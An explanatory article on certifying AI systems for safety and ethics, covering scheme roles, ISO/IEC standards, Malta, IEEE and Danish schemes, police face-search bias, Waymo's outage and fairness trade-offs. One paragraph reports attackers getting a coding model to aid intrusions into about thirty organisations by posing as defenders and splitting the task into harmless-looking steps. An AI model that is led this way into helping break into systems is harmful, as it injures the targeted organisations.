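# Certifying the safety and ethics of AI by sector

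## What is AI certification, and who does what in a scheme?

AI certification means checking an AI system, or the people and organisations behind it, against written criteria and then issuing a formal statement that the criteria are met. The statement can be a certificate, a mark on a product or an entry in a public register. Governments, engineering bodies and trade groups began proposing such schemes around 2018, borrowing most of their methods from older schemes for areas such as electrical goods, factory management and professional skills.

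Certification is usually used because sellers know more than buyers. A school that buys a program for marking essays can see whether it is fast. But the school would have to compare hundreds of essays, more than a single teacher is likely to, to find out whether the program gives lower marks to pupils who write in a second language. The school also cannot see how thoroughly the maker tested the program before selling it. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) call this kind of bias a "credence attribute", which outsiders can detect only through repeated observation or at great cost. The testing history is a "Potemkin attribute", which outsiders cannot detect without inside information. A certifier with access to the company can report on both.

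### What counts as certification

Cihon and colleagues define certification as the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria, which includes a company vouching for itself. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, limits certification to attestation by a third party and calls a company's statement about its own product a "declaration". Both definitions are in use, so an AI system described as "certified" may never have been assessed by an outside party.

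Several other terms are closely related to certification. A standard is a document of requirements, and a company can follow one without anybody checking. An audit is one way of checking, in which somebody gathers information and works out how far the requirements are met. Audits, tests and inspections are all forms of conformity assessment. An audit may not lead to a certificate, either because the results were poor or because nobody asked for one. A label or mark shows the public that something has been certified, though a company can also print one without any certification. Accreditation is official confirmation that a certification body is competent to certify, except in US health care, where the word means approval of the hospital or other supplier itself.

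Certificates are easy to mistake for licences, which give legal permission. In April 2026 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority recognised a government pilot project that uses AI in utilities. Its *Mark of Credit* (2026) expressly states that it is not a licence, authorisation or regulatory approval to operate, unless a law provides otherwise. ISO/IEC similarly cautions that any attestation conveys assurance but does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee.

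### The roles, and the four things a scheme can certify

A certification scheme is a set of rules that describes what is to be certified, the requirements it must meet and how it is checked. The scheme owner, which may be a regulator, a trade association or a certification body, writes and maintains those rules. The applicant controls what is to be certified and asks for the certificate. The assessor gathers and evaluates the evidence, and the certifier decides whether to issue the certificate. The audience (customers, regulators, the public) relies on the certificate.

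One organisation can fill several of these roles, and how a scheme divides them affects how far an outsider should trust it. In CertifAIEd, an AI ethics scheme run by the engineers' association IEEE, the applicant works with an assessor and submits a document called a Case for Ethics, which a separate certifier authorised by IEEE reviews. By contrast, Cihon and colleagues worried about a Danish design in which a single body, dependent on certification fees, would set the criteria, review the applications and carry out the audits.

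All four kinds of certificate already exist for AI. The CertifAIEd mark is for products, and according to IEEE, the City of Vienna was the first city to earn it. For persons, IEEE offers a professional certificate to people who have used AI at work for at least a year, take a course and sit an IEEE exam. For processes, the French testing laboratory LNE offers *Certification of processes for AI*, which covers how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains machine-learning systems. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation can get a management-system certificate, which attests that it has suitable procedures.

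Buyers can easily overestimate what the last two cover. Delaborde (2023), presenting the LNE scheme, stated that it does not certify the AI product itself. A company could hold both LNE's certificate and one under ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell an essay-marking tool that nobody outside the company had tested.

An assessment's reliability depends partly on who carries it out. If the essay marker's own developers test it, that is first-party assessment, and it remains so if the company hires a consultant it controls. If a school authority tests the program before buying it, that is second-party assessment, because the authority has an interest as a user. ISO/IEC also puts consumer groups and regulators who enforce consumer protection law in this category. A third-party assessor must be independent of the supplier and have no user interest. Cihon and colleagues judged self-certification the easiest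 kind to set up but poor at keeping certificates accurate, because of the conflict of interest. A false certificate of this sort is an example of what they call symbol-substance decoupling. They judged third-party schemes for AI systems more accurate but harder to run, since such schemes need qualified assessors for a product nobody has much experience with.

### One product's path through a scheme

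Suppose an association of examination boards owns a scheme for essay-marking software, and a small company applies for a certificate.

The association has to write the criteria first. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft of new guidelines for scheme designers (numbered 17067), advises stating requirements as results, with limits and tolerances. For example, an assessor can test whether "on 2,000 essays, the program comes within one grade of two human examiners at least 95% of the time, and at least 93% of the time for every group of pupils" (the figures are invented), but not whether "the program marks fairly". The association also has to choose how tightly to prescribe the method. Loose rules fit many products but let assessors reach different answers about the same one, while very detailed rules give consistent results but make the scheme narrow and slow to improve.

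The company then applies, naming the version of the program, its intended use (say, English essays by pupils aged 14 to 16) and a person responsible for it. Malta's regulator asks for much the same in a "blueprint". The template in the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* (2023) has headings for purpose, responsibilities, data flows, test results and known limitations.

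The assessor then gathers evidence by reading the development records, interviewing staff, and finally running the program on essays that the company has never seen. The unseen essays are important because, as Cihon and colleagues report, research on older schemes favours assessors who collect their own evidence over those who rely on the applicant's paperwork. The scheme needs a rule for cases where the program passes overall but marks second-language writers too low, including whether the fault is minor or major and how long the company has to fix it. In such a case, the company retrains the program and the assessor tests it again.

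The certifier now reviews the file to judge whether the evidence was suitable and sufficient, then decides whether to certify the program. If it refuses, the company can appeal first to the certifier and then, if that fails, to the association. If it approves, it issues a certificate that unambiguously identifies the program and gives an expiry date. The association adds the certificate to a public register, where a school can look it up, and a contract controls how the company may use the mark.

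The next step is surveillance, which means checks made while the certificate is still valid. The ISO/IEC draft describes several types of product scheme, which differ mainly in their surveillance. In the simplest (type 1a), the assessor tests samples once and the certificate covers no later production. In type 5, the certifier can keep checking by sampling from the factory or the open market, inspecting production and auditing the management system. For the essay marker, market sampling might mean getting the program the way a school would and testing it on new essays. The draft also allows for continuous automated monitoring. Under the draft, scheme owners should decide in advance how far a product can change before it needs a new assessment.

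If the company swaps the language model inside its program in the eighth month and a spot check finds the old bias back, the certifier can suspend (temporarily restrict) the certificate until the company fixes the fault. If the company does not fix it, the certifier withdraws the certificate, the register shows the change, and the company has to stop advertising the mark. If the certificate remains valid, the company applies for renewal before it expires, and the assessment starts over.

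How long a certificate lasts varies considerably. Under *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Management Systems*, the terms of the commercial certifier DEKRA, a certificate lasts up to three years, with two surveillance audits. Malta's mark for the utilities pilot lasts one year, but its exact dates are unclear. The dates on the cover are 1 January to 31 December 2026, while the letter inside, dated 16 April, makes the mark valid for a year from the date of issue.

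### Who checks the checkers

The school knows no more about the certifier than it did about the software company. The usual solution is accreditation, in which an accreditation body examines the certifier for competence, impartiality and consistency. It uses a standard from the ISO/IEC 17000 series that depends on what the certifier certifies. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to certifiers of products, processes and services, ISO/IEC 17021-1 to certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 17024 to certifiers of persons. The essay marker's certifier would need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065. Accreditation for auditing management systems would be no evidence that it can test software.

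ISO and IEC published a new edition of 17024 in March 2026. According to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*, it adds requirements on the use of AI in the certification process itself. IAS (2026), an accreditation body, told its clients that accredited certifiers have 36 months to move to the new edition, so a certificate of personal competence may still rest on the older rules for some time.

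Accreditation bodies in turn belong to an international organisation. Since 1 January 2026 this has been Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* says combines the roles of two older bodies, one for laboratories and one for certification. It runs a mutual recognition arrangement, so that a certificate from an accredited body in one country can count in another. Such arrangements normally rely on peer assessment, in which members examine one another and no independent body oversees them.

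A scheme does not have to use any of this. The owner can require accreditation, peer assessment or its own qualification. Malta's regulator approves its assessors itself, and IEEE trains and authorises its own. Accreditation shows that a certifier works properly in general, but whatever the standard, any single certificate can still be wrong. The ISO/IEC draft therefore suggests that scheme owners repeat some of the certifiers' work and, if they like, keep secret which cases they will pick.

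### What makes a scheme sector-wide

A sector-wide scheme has one set of criteria, assessment rules and certificates for all suppliers or users of AI in an industry. In the example, every company that sells essay-marking software to schools would face the same test, so a school could compare certificates directly. The scheme can still have many certifiers. The ISO/IEC draft advises scheme owners to admit enough of them that applicants have a reasonable choice, and to give companies access on equal terms.

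An industry's guidance for its schemes may list elements that every scheme in the sector should contain, but it is not itself a sector-wide scheme, because nobody can certify against it until someone sets the requirements and the method of checking. A general scheme with customers in education is not sector-wide either, because its criteria don't address what goes wrong in schools. Malta's framework is mostly general. It sorts applicants by technology (AI, cloud computing, connected devices, distributed ledgers), and only its lowest level, a self-assessment, is specific to a sector.

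### The first AI schemes, 2018 to 2021

Cihon and colleagues surveyed seven early AI certification programmes and proposals in 2021. Two were courses for individuals and one was a European Commission white paper. The other four were attempts to certify AI systems or the companies behind them, and none of those four was designed for a single industry.

In October 2019 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority announced an AI certification programme that its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) called the world's first national one. The programme opened in the summer of 2020 and certified a system for one particular use. Most applicants had to build in a "harness" to contain specified failures and a "forensic node", a log of the system's activity kept physically in Malta. By May 2021 nobody had applied. Cost may have been one reason. Lovin Malta, a news site, reported a certification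 fee of €40,000, with renewal after two years, for blockchain software, which the authority already handled. The authority added a sandbox, a supervised trial programme, in 2022. At the end of 2023 it issued the present four-level framework, in which only the top level leads to something called certification. The utilities pilot of 2026 got its mark at level 1, the sandbox, after a review that left only "minor or non-critical" issues.

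IEEE's programme was still under development in 2021, and IEEE had not decided whether an auditor would verify applications. It later became CertifAIEd, which includes independent assessment and adds privacy to the original subjects of transparency, accountability and bias. In 2026 IEEE also sells a lighter option, in which a licensed assessor gives a product a basic review and the company pays $499 a year for a place in a register and an "assessed with" logo. IEEE says this review falls short of its certification, but shoppers may not notice the difference between the two logos.

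The Danish plan grew out of advice from two expert groups in 2018 and 2019 and became the D-seal, which opened in September 2021. It certifies companies for IT security and responsible use of data. More than 50 companies were already going through the process at the launch, according to Information Age's *Denmark launches seal of approval for tech*. That was a much better start than Malta's. But the seal's criteria are among the broadest in the survey, and AI is only one part of them. One early holder was a web shop that sells posters, according to DataEthics.eu's *Danish Labeling Program for Digital Accountability*. The seal was apparently still running in April 2026, judging by the security firm SecureFirst's *What is the D-mark?* (2026).

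In 2018 Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, proposed a "Turing Certification" for low-risk AI systems and the organisations that develop them, modelled partly on FairTrade. Cihon and colleagues found no public discussion of it after 2019, and the scheme seems never to have started.

They also found that none of the seven schemes certified processes. LNE was already building one that did, on a timetable from September 2020 to September 2021.

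Malta's timing was part of the trouble. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the UK government unit CDEI, drew on interviews with experts from fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. It found that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and testing methods. ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval when the paper was published that July. Malta had opened for applications three years earlier and had to write its own criteria.

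## Which AI risks can certification reduce?

Certification works best against faults that an assessor can measure before a sale and the applicant can fix, such as a product's unequal error rates or a company's failure to train its staff. It does much less to reduce harm from how people use a product, from many systems acting at once, or from a society's decision to use a technology at all.

### Why buyers struggle to choose and to monitor

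A buyer who knows less than the seller has two problems, which Cihon and colleagues call selection and monitoring. A school faces the selection problem when it compares offers of essay-marking software. It faces the monitoring problem for as long as it uses the software, because the company can change the program or cut back its testing without the school noticing.

If buyers can't tell good products from bad, they will pay only what an average one is worth. Suppose a good essay-marking program is worth £10,000 to a school and a bad one £2,000, and half of those on sale are bad. A school that can't tell them apart should pay at most £6,000. If a good program costs £7,000 to build and support, its maker loses money and leaves the market. The share of bad programs then rises, schools offer even less, and more makers of good programs leave. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the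 slang for a bad used car.

Real buyers also learn from experience, which might stop the slide. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 330 people, who judged skin-cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, a participant could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Participants with no information about the systems used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and their guesses about the share of bad systems barely improved. The experiment was harder than most real purchases because the systems changed every round, so nobody could stay with a good one. But a school that buys one program every few years has far fewer chances to learn than the participants did.

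### Credence and Potemkin attributes

Bias is the standard example of a credence attribute in AI, because it is visible only as a pattern across many cases. Other examples are privacy across many settings and safety under rare conditions.

British police have software that compares a suspect's picture with photographs of people they have detained. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 actors, extras and police cadets and ran 3,914 searches for people they knew were missing from a database of about 180,000 images, so any match was false. With the software set to report matches scoring 0.8 or more for similarity, 0.04% of searches for white subjects produced a false match, compared with 4.0% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects overall and 9.9% for Black women. No single officer could have worked out these differences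 from casework, because an officer sees one list of possible matches at a time and usually does not know whether the suspect is in the database.

A third party can run thousands of searches once and share the result with every buyer. Otherwise, each police force would have to pay for its own test or go without one.

Potemkin attributes are qualities of a product that outsiders cannot detect, however many observations they make. Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2004), in *The Quality of Audits*, gave organic farming and animal welfare as examples from food, because no laboratory analysis of the product can reveal them. They also explained why a seller's own promise is less credible for these attributes. Heavy spending on advertising a product's quality makes the promise more believable when outsiders can eventually expose a lie, because the company then has a lot to lose. Lying about a Potemkin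 attribute carries almost no risk, since no outsider can ever expose it.

A school also can't tell from an AI essay marker whether its maker ran fifty tests or fifty thousand. A third party with access to the company can read the test logs, question the developers and repeat some of the tests. It loses much of this advantage if the company chooses which records it sees.

In *Informative Certification*, Celik and Strausz (2026) draw a related distinction between certification that reveals what the seller already knows and certification that uncovers facts nobody knew. The owner of a used car knows roughly how good it is, and the decision to have it certified reveals some of that, but the owner may not know the exact tyre wear. Similarly, the maker of the essay marker knows how much it tested the program, but may not know that the program underrates second-language writers.

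In one model, a certifier with no competitors gets sellers to reveal everything they know but deliberately limits how much new information its tests produce. Sellers who expect to do well gain most from an informative test, and the certifier has to leave them a larger share of the proceeds to stop them choosing a cheaper option. The certifier therefore makes more profit by testing less than would be best for society, even though testing costs nothing in the model. A sector-wide scheme with a single certifier could have this problem, which is a reason for the scheme owner to prescribe the tests.

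### Why a company would improve to get a certificate

Suppose a certificate brings a company extra sales worth B, and meeting the criteria costs it C. An assessor passes 95% of products that meet the criteria and 20% of those that do not. Meeting the criteria therefore raises the company's chance of a certificate by 75 percentage points, which is profitable if 0.75 × B is greater than C. If the assessor were careless and passed half of the products that do not meet the criteria, the gain would fall to 0.45 × B, and some companies would do better to skip the work and apply anyway.

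A certificate's value to a company depends on its buyers. If schools do not care about bias, or have never heard of the mark, the certificate is worth little to a company that sells to them. Cihon and colleagues say that failing an assessment should hurt a company's reputation or sales, but that the assessment itself should not be onerous, or good applicants will stay away. They cite studies of ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management, which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices, and that companies with those practices had better environmental results. These are correlations, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to apply.

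Sellers can earn more when certification is inaccurate. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) considers two sellers whose products are equally good. If a certifier rates both correctly, buyers see no difference and the sellers compete on price until their profit disappears. If the certifier makes random errors, one product sometimes looks better and its seller can charge more. In the paper's theory, this benefit outweighs the drawbacks of inaccurate ratings only when buyers particularly dislike disappointment. In its laboratory experiments, however, sellers earned more under inaccurate certification in most settings, especially when the products were similar in quality. An industry that designs its own certification scheme may therefore have little incentive to make it accurate.

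### What a buyer can learn from a certificate

A buyer wants to know how likely a certified product is to be bad, meaning that it does not meet the criteria. That depends on the applicants as well as the assessor. The table keeps the pass rates at 95% and 20% and changes only the applicants. All figures are illustrative, and the counts are averages.

| Out of 100 applicants | 70 meet the criteria | 40 meet the criteria |
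|---|---|---|
| Good products certified | 66.5 | 38 |
| Bad products certified | 6 | 12 |
| Total certified | 72.5 | 50 |
| Bad share of certified products | about 8% | 24% |

In general, if g is the share of applicants that meet the criteria, p the pass rate for good products and f the pass rate for bad ones, the bad share of certified products is:

(1 − g) × f ÷ [(1 − g) × f + g × p]

The assessor is equally careful in both columns, but a certificate from the weaker group is about three times as likely to be wrong. To bring the share of wrong certificates in that group down to 8%, the assessor would have to pass under 6% of bad products instead of 20%. New industries may well resemble the weaker group, because few companies have had time to learn what good practice is.

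Buyers rarely know g, but a scheme owner can help them estimate it by publishing how many applicants fail. With these pass rates, 72.5% of applicants succeed in the first group and 50% in the second, but buyers cannot see this difference if the scheme publishes only its successes.

Erlei and colleagues also tested an imperfect label. Every good system carried a high accuracy score, but so did a third of the bad ones. Participants earned 30 coins for each correct answer. With six bad systems in ten, the researchers' model predicts that relying on AI would cost a participant 3 coins per decision without the label and earn 3 coins with it. In the experiment, the label raised earnings over ten decisions by about 36 coins when three systems in ten were bad, and by 24 when six were. When nine in ten were bad, the gain was 8 coins and could have been due to chance. The label was easier to use than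 most certificates because a low score always meant a bad system, whereas in a voluntary scheme, a product with no certificate may be bad or its maker may never have applied.

### Risks that suit certification well

The calculation assumes that the assessor can tell good products from bad ones in advance, and that the product in use behaves like the one tested. It also helps if the applicant can fix the problems the assessor finds.

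**Measurable defects in a defined use** fit these assumptions best, and the police software is a documented case. According to *Summary* (2025), the UK government's account of the test, face search was added to the Police National Database in 2013 and upgraded in 2021. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, but the Home Office, the ministry responsible, commissioned the independent test only in winter 2023 and published the results in December 2025.

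An assessor who set a limit on the gap between groups would have failed the software at a threshold of 0.8, possibly years earlier. At 0.9 the assessor would have found no false matches, so the certificate would need to state the threshold. But at 0.9 the software found the right person in only 91.9% of searches, down from almost 100% with no threshold. It also found Asian subjects more often than white subjects, and white subjects more often than Black subjects, so whether it counts as fair at 0.9 depends on how fairness is measured.

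The certificate would also need to name the software version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* pointed out that the police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was current. A certificate for one version would be poor evidence about the other. A laboratory pass might still overstate how well the software works in practice, since the test photographs were mostly sharp and well framed.

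Certification can also reduce the risk of **poor organisational controls**, but it has to certify the organisation. The government's account stressed that police treat a facial recognition match as a lead, never as evidence, and that trained staff review each one. In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know this rule, and some acted on possible matches without enough further enquiries. Police had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's coverage.

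An assessor could have found all of this by interviewing a sample of investigators, following some matches through the case files and comparing the database with the deletion schedule. The assessor could also have asked who receives bad test results. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, first heard about the bias in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). None of these checks would have revealed the false-match rates, because measuring them required testing the software.

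### Risks that suit certification badly

**Misuse by the user** happens after the assessment is finished. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. The attackers told the model that it was doing defensive security work and split the job into harmless-looking steps. An assessor could have measured how often the model refuses known kinds of harmful request, which would have been useful. But a certificate doesn't bind attackers, who can keep trying new ways to disguise a request until one works.

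Users without bad intentions can also change a system so that its test results no longer apply. Police chiefs learned of the bias in the face-search software in September 2024 and ordered a stricter threshold, which greatly reduced it. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of fewer leads, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. A product certificate for the stricter setting would have stayed accurate, but the public would have learned nothing from it about the searches police were running. The scheme owner could require the maker to lock the setting, or certify the police forces as well, which would make part of the problem a matter of organisational controls.

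**Interactions among many systems** may not show up when an assessor tests one of them. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and that many of Waymo's self-driving taxis stopped in the streets, some in the middle of intersections. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and added to the congestion.

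This can happen even if no car is faulty. If the remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute but receive 150, then after ten minutes 500 cars are waiting (these figures are also invented). The waiting cars then get in each other's way. Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that the jam may be hard to clear if the company manages each car independently.

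An assessor would probably have passed a single car tested at one dark signal, but might have caught the problem by testing the whole fleet operation with a sudden surge of requests. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles, similarly argued that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Such tests help only with emergencies that somebody anticipates. They are also harder to arrange when the systems belong to rival companies, since no single applicant can fix the fault.

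**Harms to society at large** can come from products that work as intended. The police database holds about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office has bought a replacement for the biased software, and says tests found no statistically significant bias in it. An assessor could properly certify the replacement, and could also have caught the overdue photographs that inspectors found in 2026. But the assessor could not settle whether police should be searching millions of faces, because that is a political choice, not a criterion an applicant can meet or fail. The government has turned to legislation, announcing new laws and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026).

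**Unprecedented dangers from the most capable models** have no agreed test. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models. The company had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. An outside assessor could have confirmed that the promised safeguards existed, but would have been as uncertain as Anthropic about the danger itself, with no past cases to show how often such a test is wrong. A false pass could also do far more harm than one in essay marking, so even a low error rate may be too high.

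Cihon and colleagues also warn that if AI reaches or exceeds human ability in many fields, people may be unable to make the corrections an assessor calls for. They suggest certifying the research programmes that build such systems while people are still in charge. That could help rival developers trust each other's safety work, but it would move the assessment back to organisational controls and leave the finished system uncertified.

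### Does certification create false reassurance?

Critics of certification can argue that it makes people less careful. A buyer who sees a mark may stop asking questions, use the product more widely and blame nobody when it fails. Yet Harbaugh, Maxwell and Rousillon observe that consumers are often unsure whether a label stands for an easy or a difficult standard.

Buyers without certificates were already at risk. In the first column of the table, 30% of the products on offer are bad, compared with 8% of the certified ones. Suppose that a school without certificates would run its own check, which catches half of the bad products and rejects no good ones. About 18% of the products it accepts would be bad. Relying entirely on the certificate would therefore lower the school's share of bad products, and using both would reduce it to about 4%.

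Greater use of AI could cancel the benefit of certification. If schools bought nearly four times as much essay-marking software because they trusted the certification mark, as many bad programs would be in use as before. Erlei and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiment. People with the label handed about as many decisions to AI systems as people without it, but they chose better systems. This result is encouraging, but the experiment was a single online session with small stakes, and the participants knew what the label measured.

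The reply fails when a buyer stops checking for a risk that the certificate does not cover. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns the company's procedures. If a school sees one and stops comparing the marks of its second-language pupils with those of other pupils, it may have ended the only test for bias that anyone was running.

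## Can ethical requirements be certified?

An assessor can certify an ethical requirement once someone has turned it into a claim that a test could disprove. Reasonable people disagree about the choices this involves, and a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell who made them or why.

### From a principle to a test

Suppose the association that certifies essay markers also wants to certify a program that warns schools which pupils are likely to fail a course. The association must turn the principle that the program should be fair into something an assessor can check. The table shows one possible way to do this, with invented figures.

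| Step | Example | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The program treats pupils fairly | How much fairness matters compared with, say, finding as many struggling pupils as possible |
| Requirement | Warnings are equally reliable for first-language and second-language pupils | What fairness means here, and which groups to compare |
| Indicator | The share of warnings that come true | Whether failing the course is a good measure of needing help |
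| Threshold | The two groups' shares differ by at most 3 percentage points | How large a difference is tolerable |
| Evidence | Last year's warnings and results from 40 schools | Whether those schools resemble future buyers, and how sure the assessor must be |

Mittelstadt, in *From principles to ethical standards under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls such decisions "hard normative questions" because answering them means adopting one interpretation of a value or stating which trade-offs are acceptable. Some of them look purely technical. If the assessor has 200 warnings from each group and 80% of warnings are right, a program whose warnings are equally accurate for both groups will still show a gap of more than 3 percentage points almost half the time by chance. The association therefore has to decide whether a doubtful result counts in favour of the company or the pupils. The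 indicator can also mislead, because correct warnings will look like mistakes if a school gives extra help to the pupils named in them and those pupils then pass.

Safety tests for electrical goods also involve choices, such as how much current may leak from a kettle. But people agree that an electric shock is harmful and on how to measure current. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, considers it difficult to write precise AI standards for discrimination, invasion of privacy and other nonphysical harms.

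### Why a scheme has to choose one kind of fairness

The requirement in the table is only one meaning of fairness. Teachers might want a warning to be equally reliable whichever group a pupil belongs to. Pupils who are going to pass might care more about having the same risk of a wrong warning as anyone else, and pupils who are going to fail about having the same chance of help. When the groups fail at different rates, an imperfect program can't satisfy all of them. The reason is a relation that holds within any group:

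FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group's pupils who will fail.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of warnings that are right.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of failing pupils whom the program misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of passing pupils who get a wrong warning.

The formula comes from counting warnings. In a group of N pupils, there are N × p × (1 − FNR) correct warnings and N × (1 − p) × FPR wrong ones. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong warnings for every correct one. Multiplying the number of correct warnings by this ratio gives the number of wrong ones, and dividing that number by N × (1 − p) gives the formula for FPR.

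Suppose the positive predictive value is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2 in both groups, but half of group A will fail and only a fifth of group B will.

| Out of 1,000 pupils | Group A (p = 50%) | Group B (p = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failing pupils with a warning | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Passing pupils with a warning | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| Warnings that are right (PPV) | 400 of 500, or 80% | 160 of 200, or 80% |
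| Failing pupils missed (FNR) | 20% | 20% |
| Passing pupils wrongly warned about (FPR) | 20% | 5% |

A passing pupil in group A is four times as likely to get a wrong warning as one in group B. Removing that difference creates another. If the program also wrongly warned 20% of passing pupils in group B, only half of its warnings there would be right. If it instead wrongly warned only 5% of passing pupils in group A and kept 80% of its warnings there right, it would miss 80% of that group's failing pupils.

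Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that this conflict is unavoidable, and used the proof to explain a dispute over COMPAS, an American program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR are equal across the two groups, the formula shows that these base rates lead to a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

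*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. Three conditions can all hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. First, scores should match outcomes in each group; for example, about 70% of people with a score of 70% should turn out to be positive cases (here, pupils who fail). Second, positive cases should have the same average score in both groups. Third, negative cases should also have the same average score in both groups. The result applies equally to people who make such predictions without a computer.

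A scheme can't avoid the problem by requiring every measure to be nearly equal across groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates. A tolerance of 15 percentage points would let the school program pass, but it would also permit the fourfold difference in wrong warnings.

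The association therefore has to choose which kind of equality it certifies, and the best choice depends on what happens after a warning. If warned pupils get free tuition, the main harm is to failing pupils who aren't warned, which is a reason to equalise the false negative rate. If they are moved to a less demanding class, wrong warnings do more damage, and the false positive rate matters more. Chouldechova notes that a high-risk rating in criminal justice can also lead to either a penalty or something closer to a benefit. Two schools could use the same program in these two ways, so the certificate needs to state the use as well as the equality measure.

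### How two existing schemes handle contested values

IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme leaves much of this choice to the applicant. Its *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022) sets out seven goals, including monitoring a system's behaviour and justifying any use of characteristics such as race or sex. Each goal has requirements, a list of evidence and a scale for scoring it. The scale usually runs from 1 to 5, with a typical pass mark of 3 ("meets baseline requirements"). For monitoring, a company must set and justify the level of bias at which it would intervene, but the specification gives no figure.

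One maker of early-warning software could therefore aim for equal false positive rates across groups, while a rival aimed for warnings that are equally reliable across groups, and both could pass. The document covers only the top of three levels of criteria, so the lower levels may narrow the choice. Some of the document's requirements are already firm. For example, a company must not move a system into a new setting without adjusting and testing it there, or cite intellectual property to block an investigation into bias.

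The media industry has its own scheme, run by the Alliance for Audited Media, a non-profit that audits publishers and advertising businesses. Its *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide* describes eight "pillars": policies, disclosure, rights and permissions, human oversight, bias, privacy, training and risk management. A publisher fills in a checklist and sends supporting documents. The alliance lists any gaps, advises on how to close them and issues the certificate once the publisher has done so. It repeats the review every year.

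Many of the controls ask whether a policy, procedure or responsible person exists. The disclosure rules are more exact, because the alliance also examines samples of AI-generated content for labels. These rules also contain value judgements. A realistic AI-generated image needs a label even if a person edits it afterwards. Text needs one only if it comes entirely from AI prompts with limited human editing, so an article that AI drafted and an editor thoroughly reworked may carry no label. The bias control applies only to publishers that build, train or modify AI models, so a publisher that recommends stories with a model it bought and did not modify could get the certificate without any check for bias.

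### England's standards for AI in schools

England's Department for Education first published safety standards for generative AI (AI that produces text or images) in January 2025. In January 2026 it added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. The department's *Generative AI* gives far more detail than either certificate about how a product should behave, so many of its clauses are easier to test.

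The section on cognitive development is meant to stop pupils from letting a machine think for them. By default, a product should start with hints, ask the pupil to attempt a step, and show a full solution only after a "genuine" attempt. Switching to a mode that gives answers more freely should take some effort or a teacher's approval, and teachers should get reports on how often pupils ask the product to do the work for them. An assessor could check most of this with scripted conversations, but would need a rule for what counts as a genuine attempt, since a pupil could just type a random number.

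Suppliers should also publish a child-development impact plan and have experts monitor the product's effects on learners. An assessor can confirm that the plan exists, but finding out whether the product weakens pupils' thinking would take a long study with a comparison group. The supplier might replace the product before the study ended.

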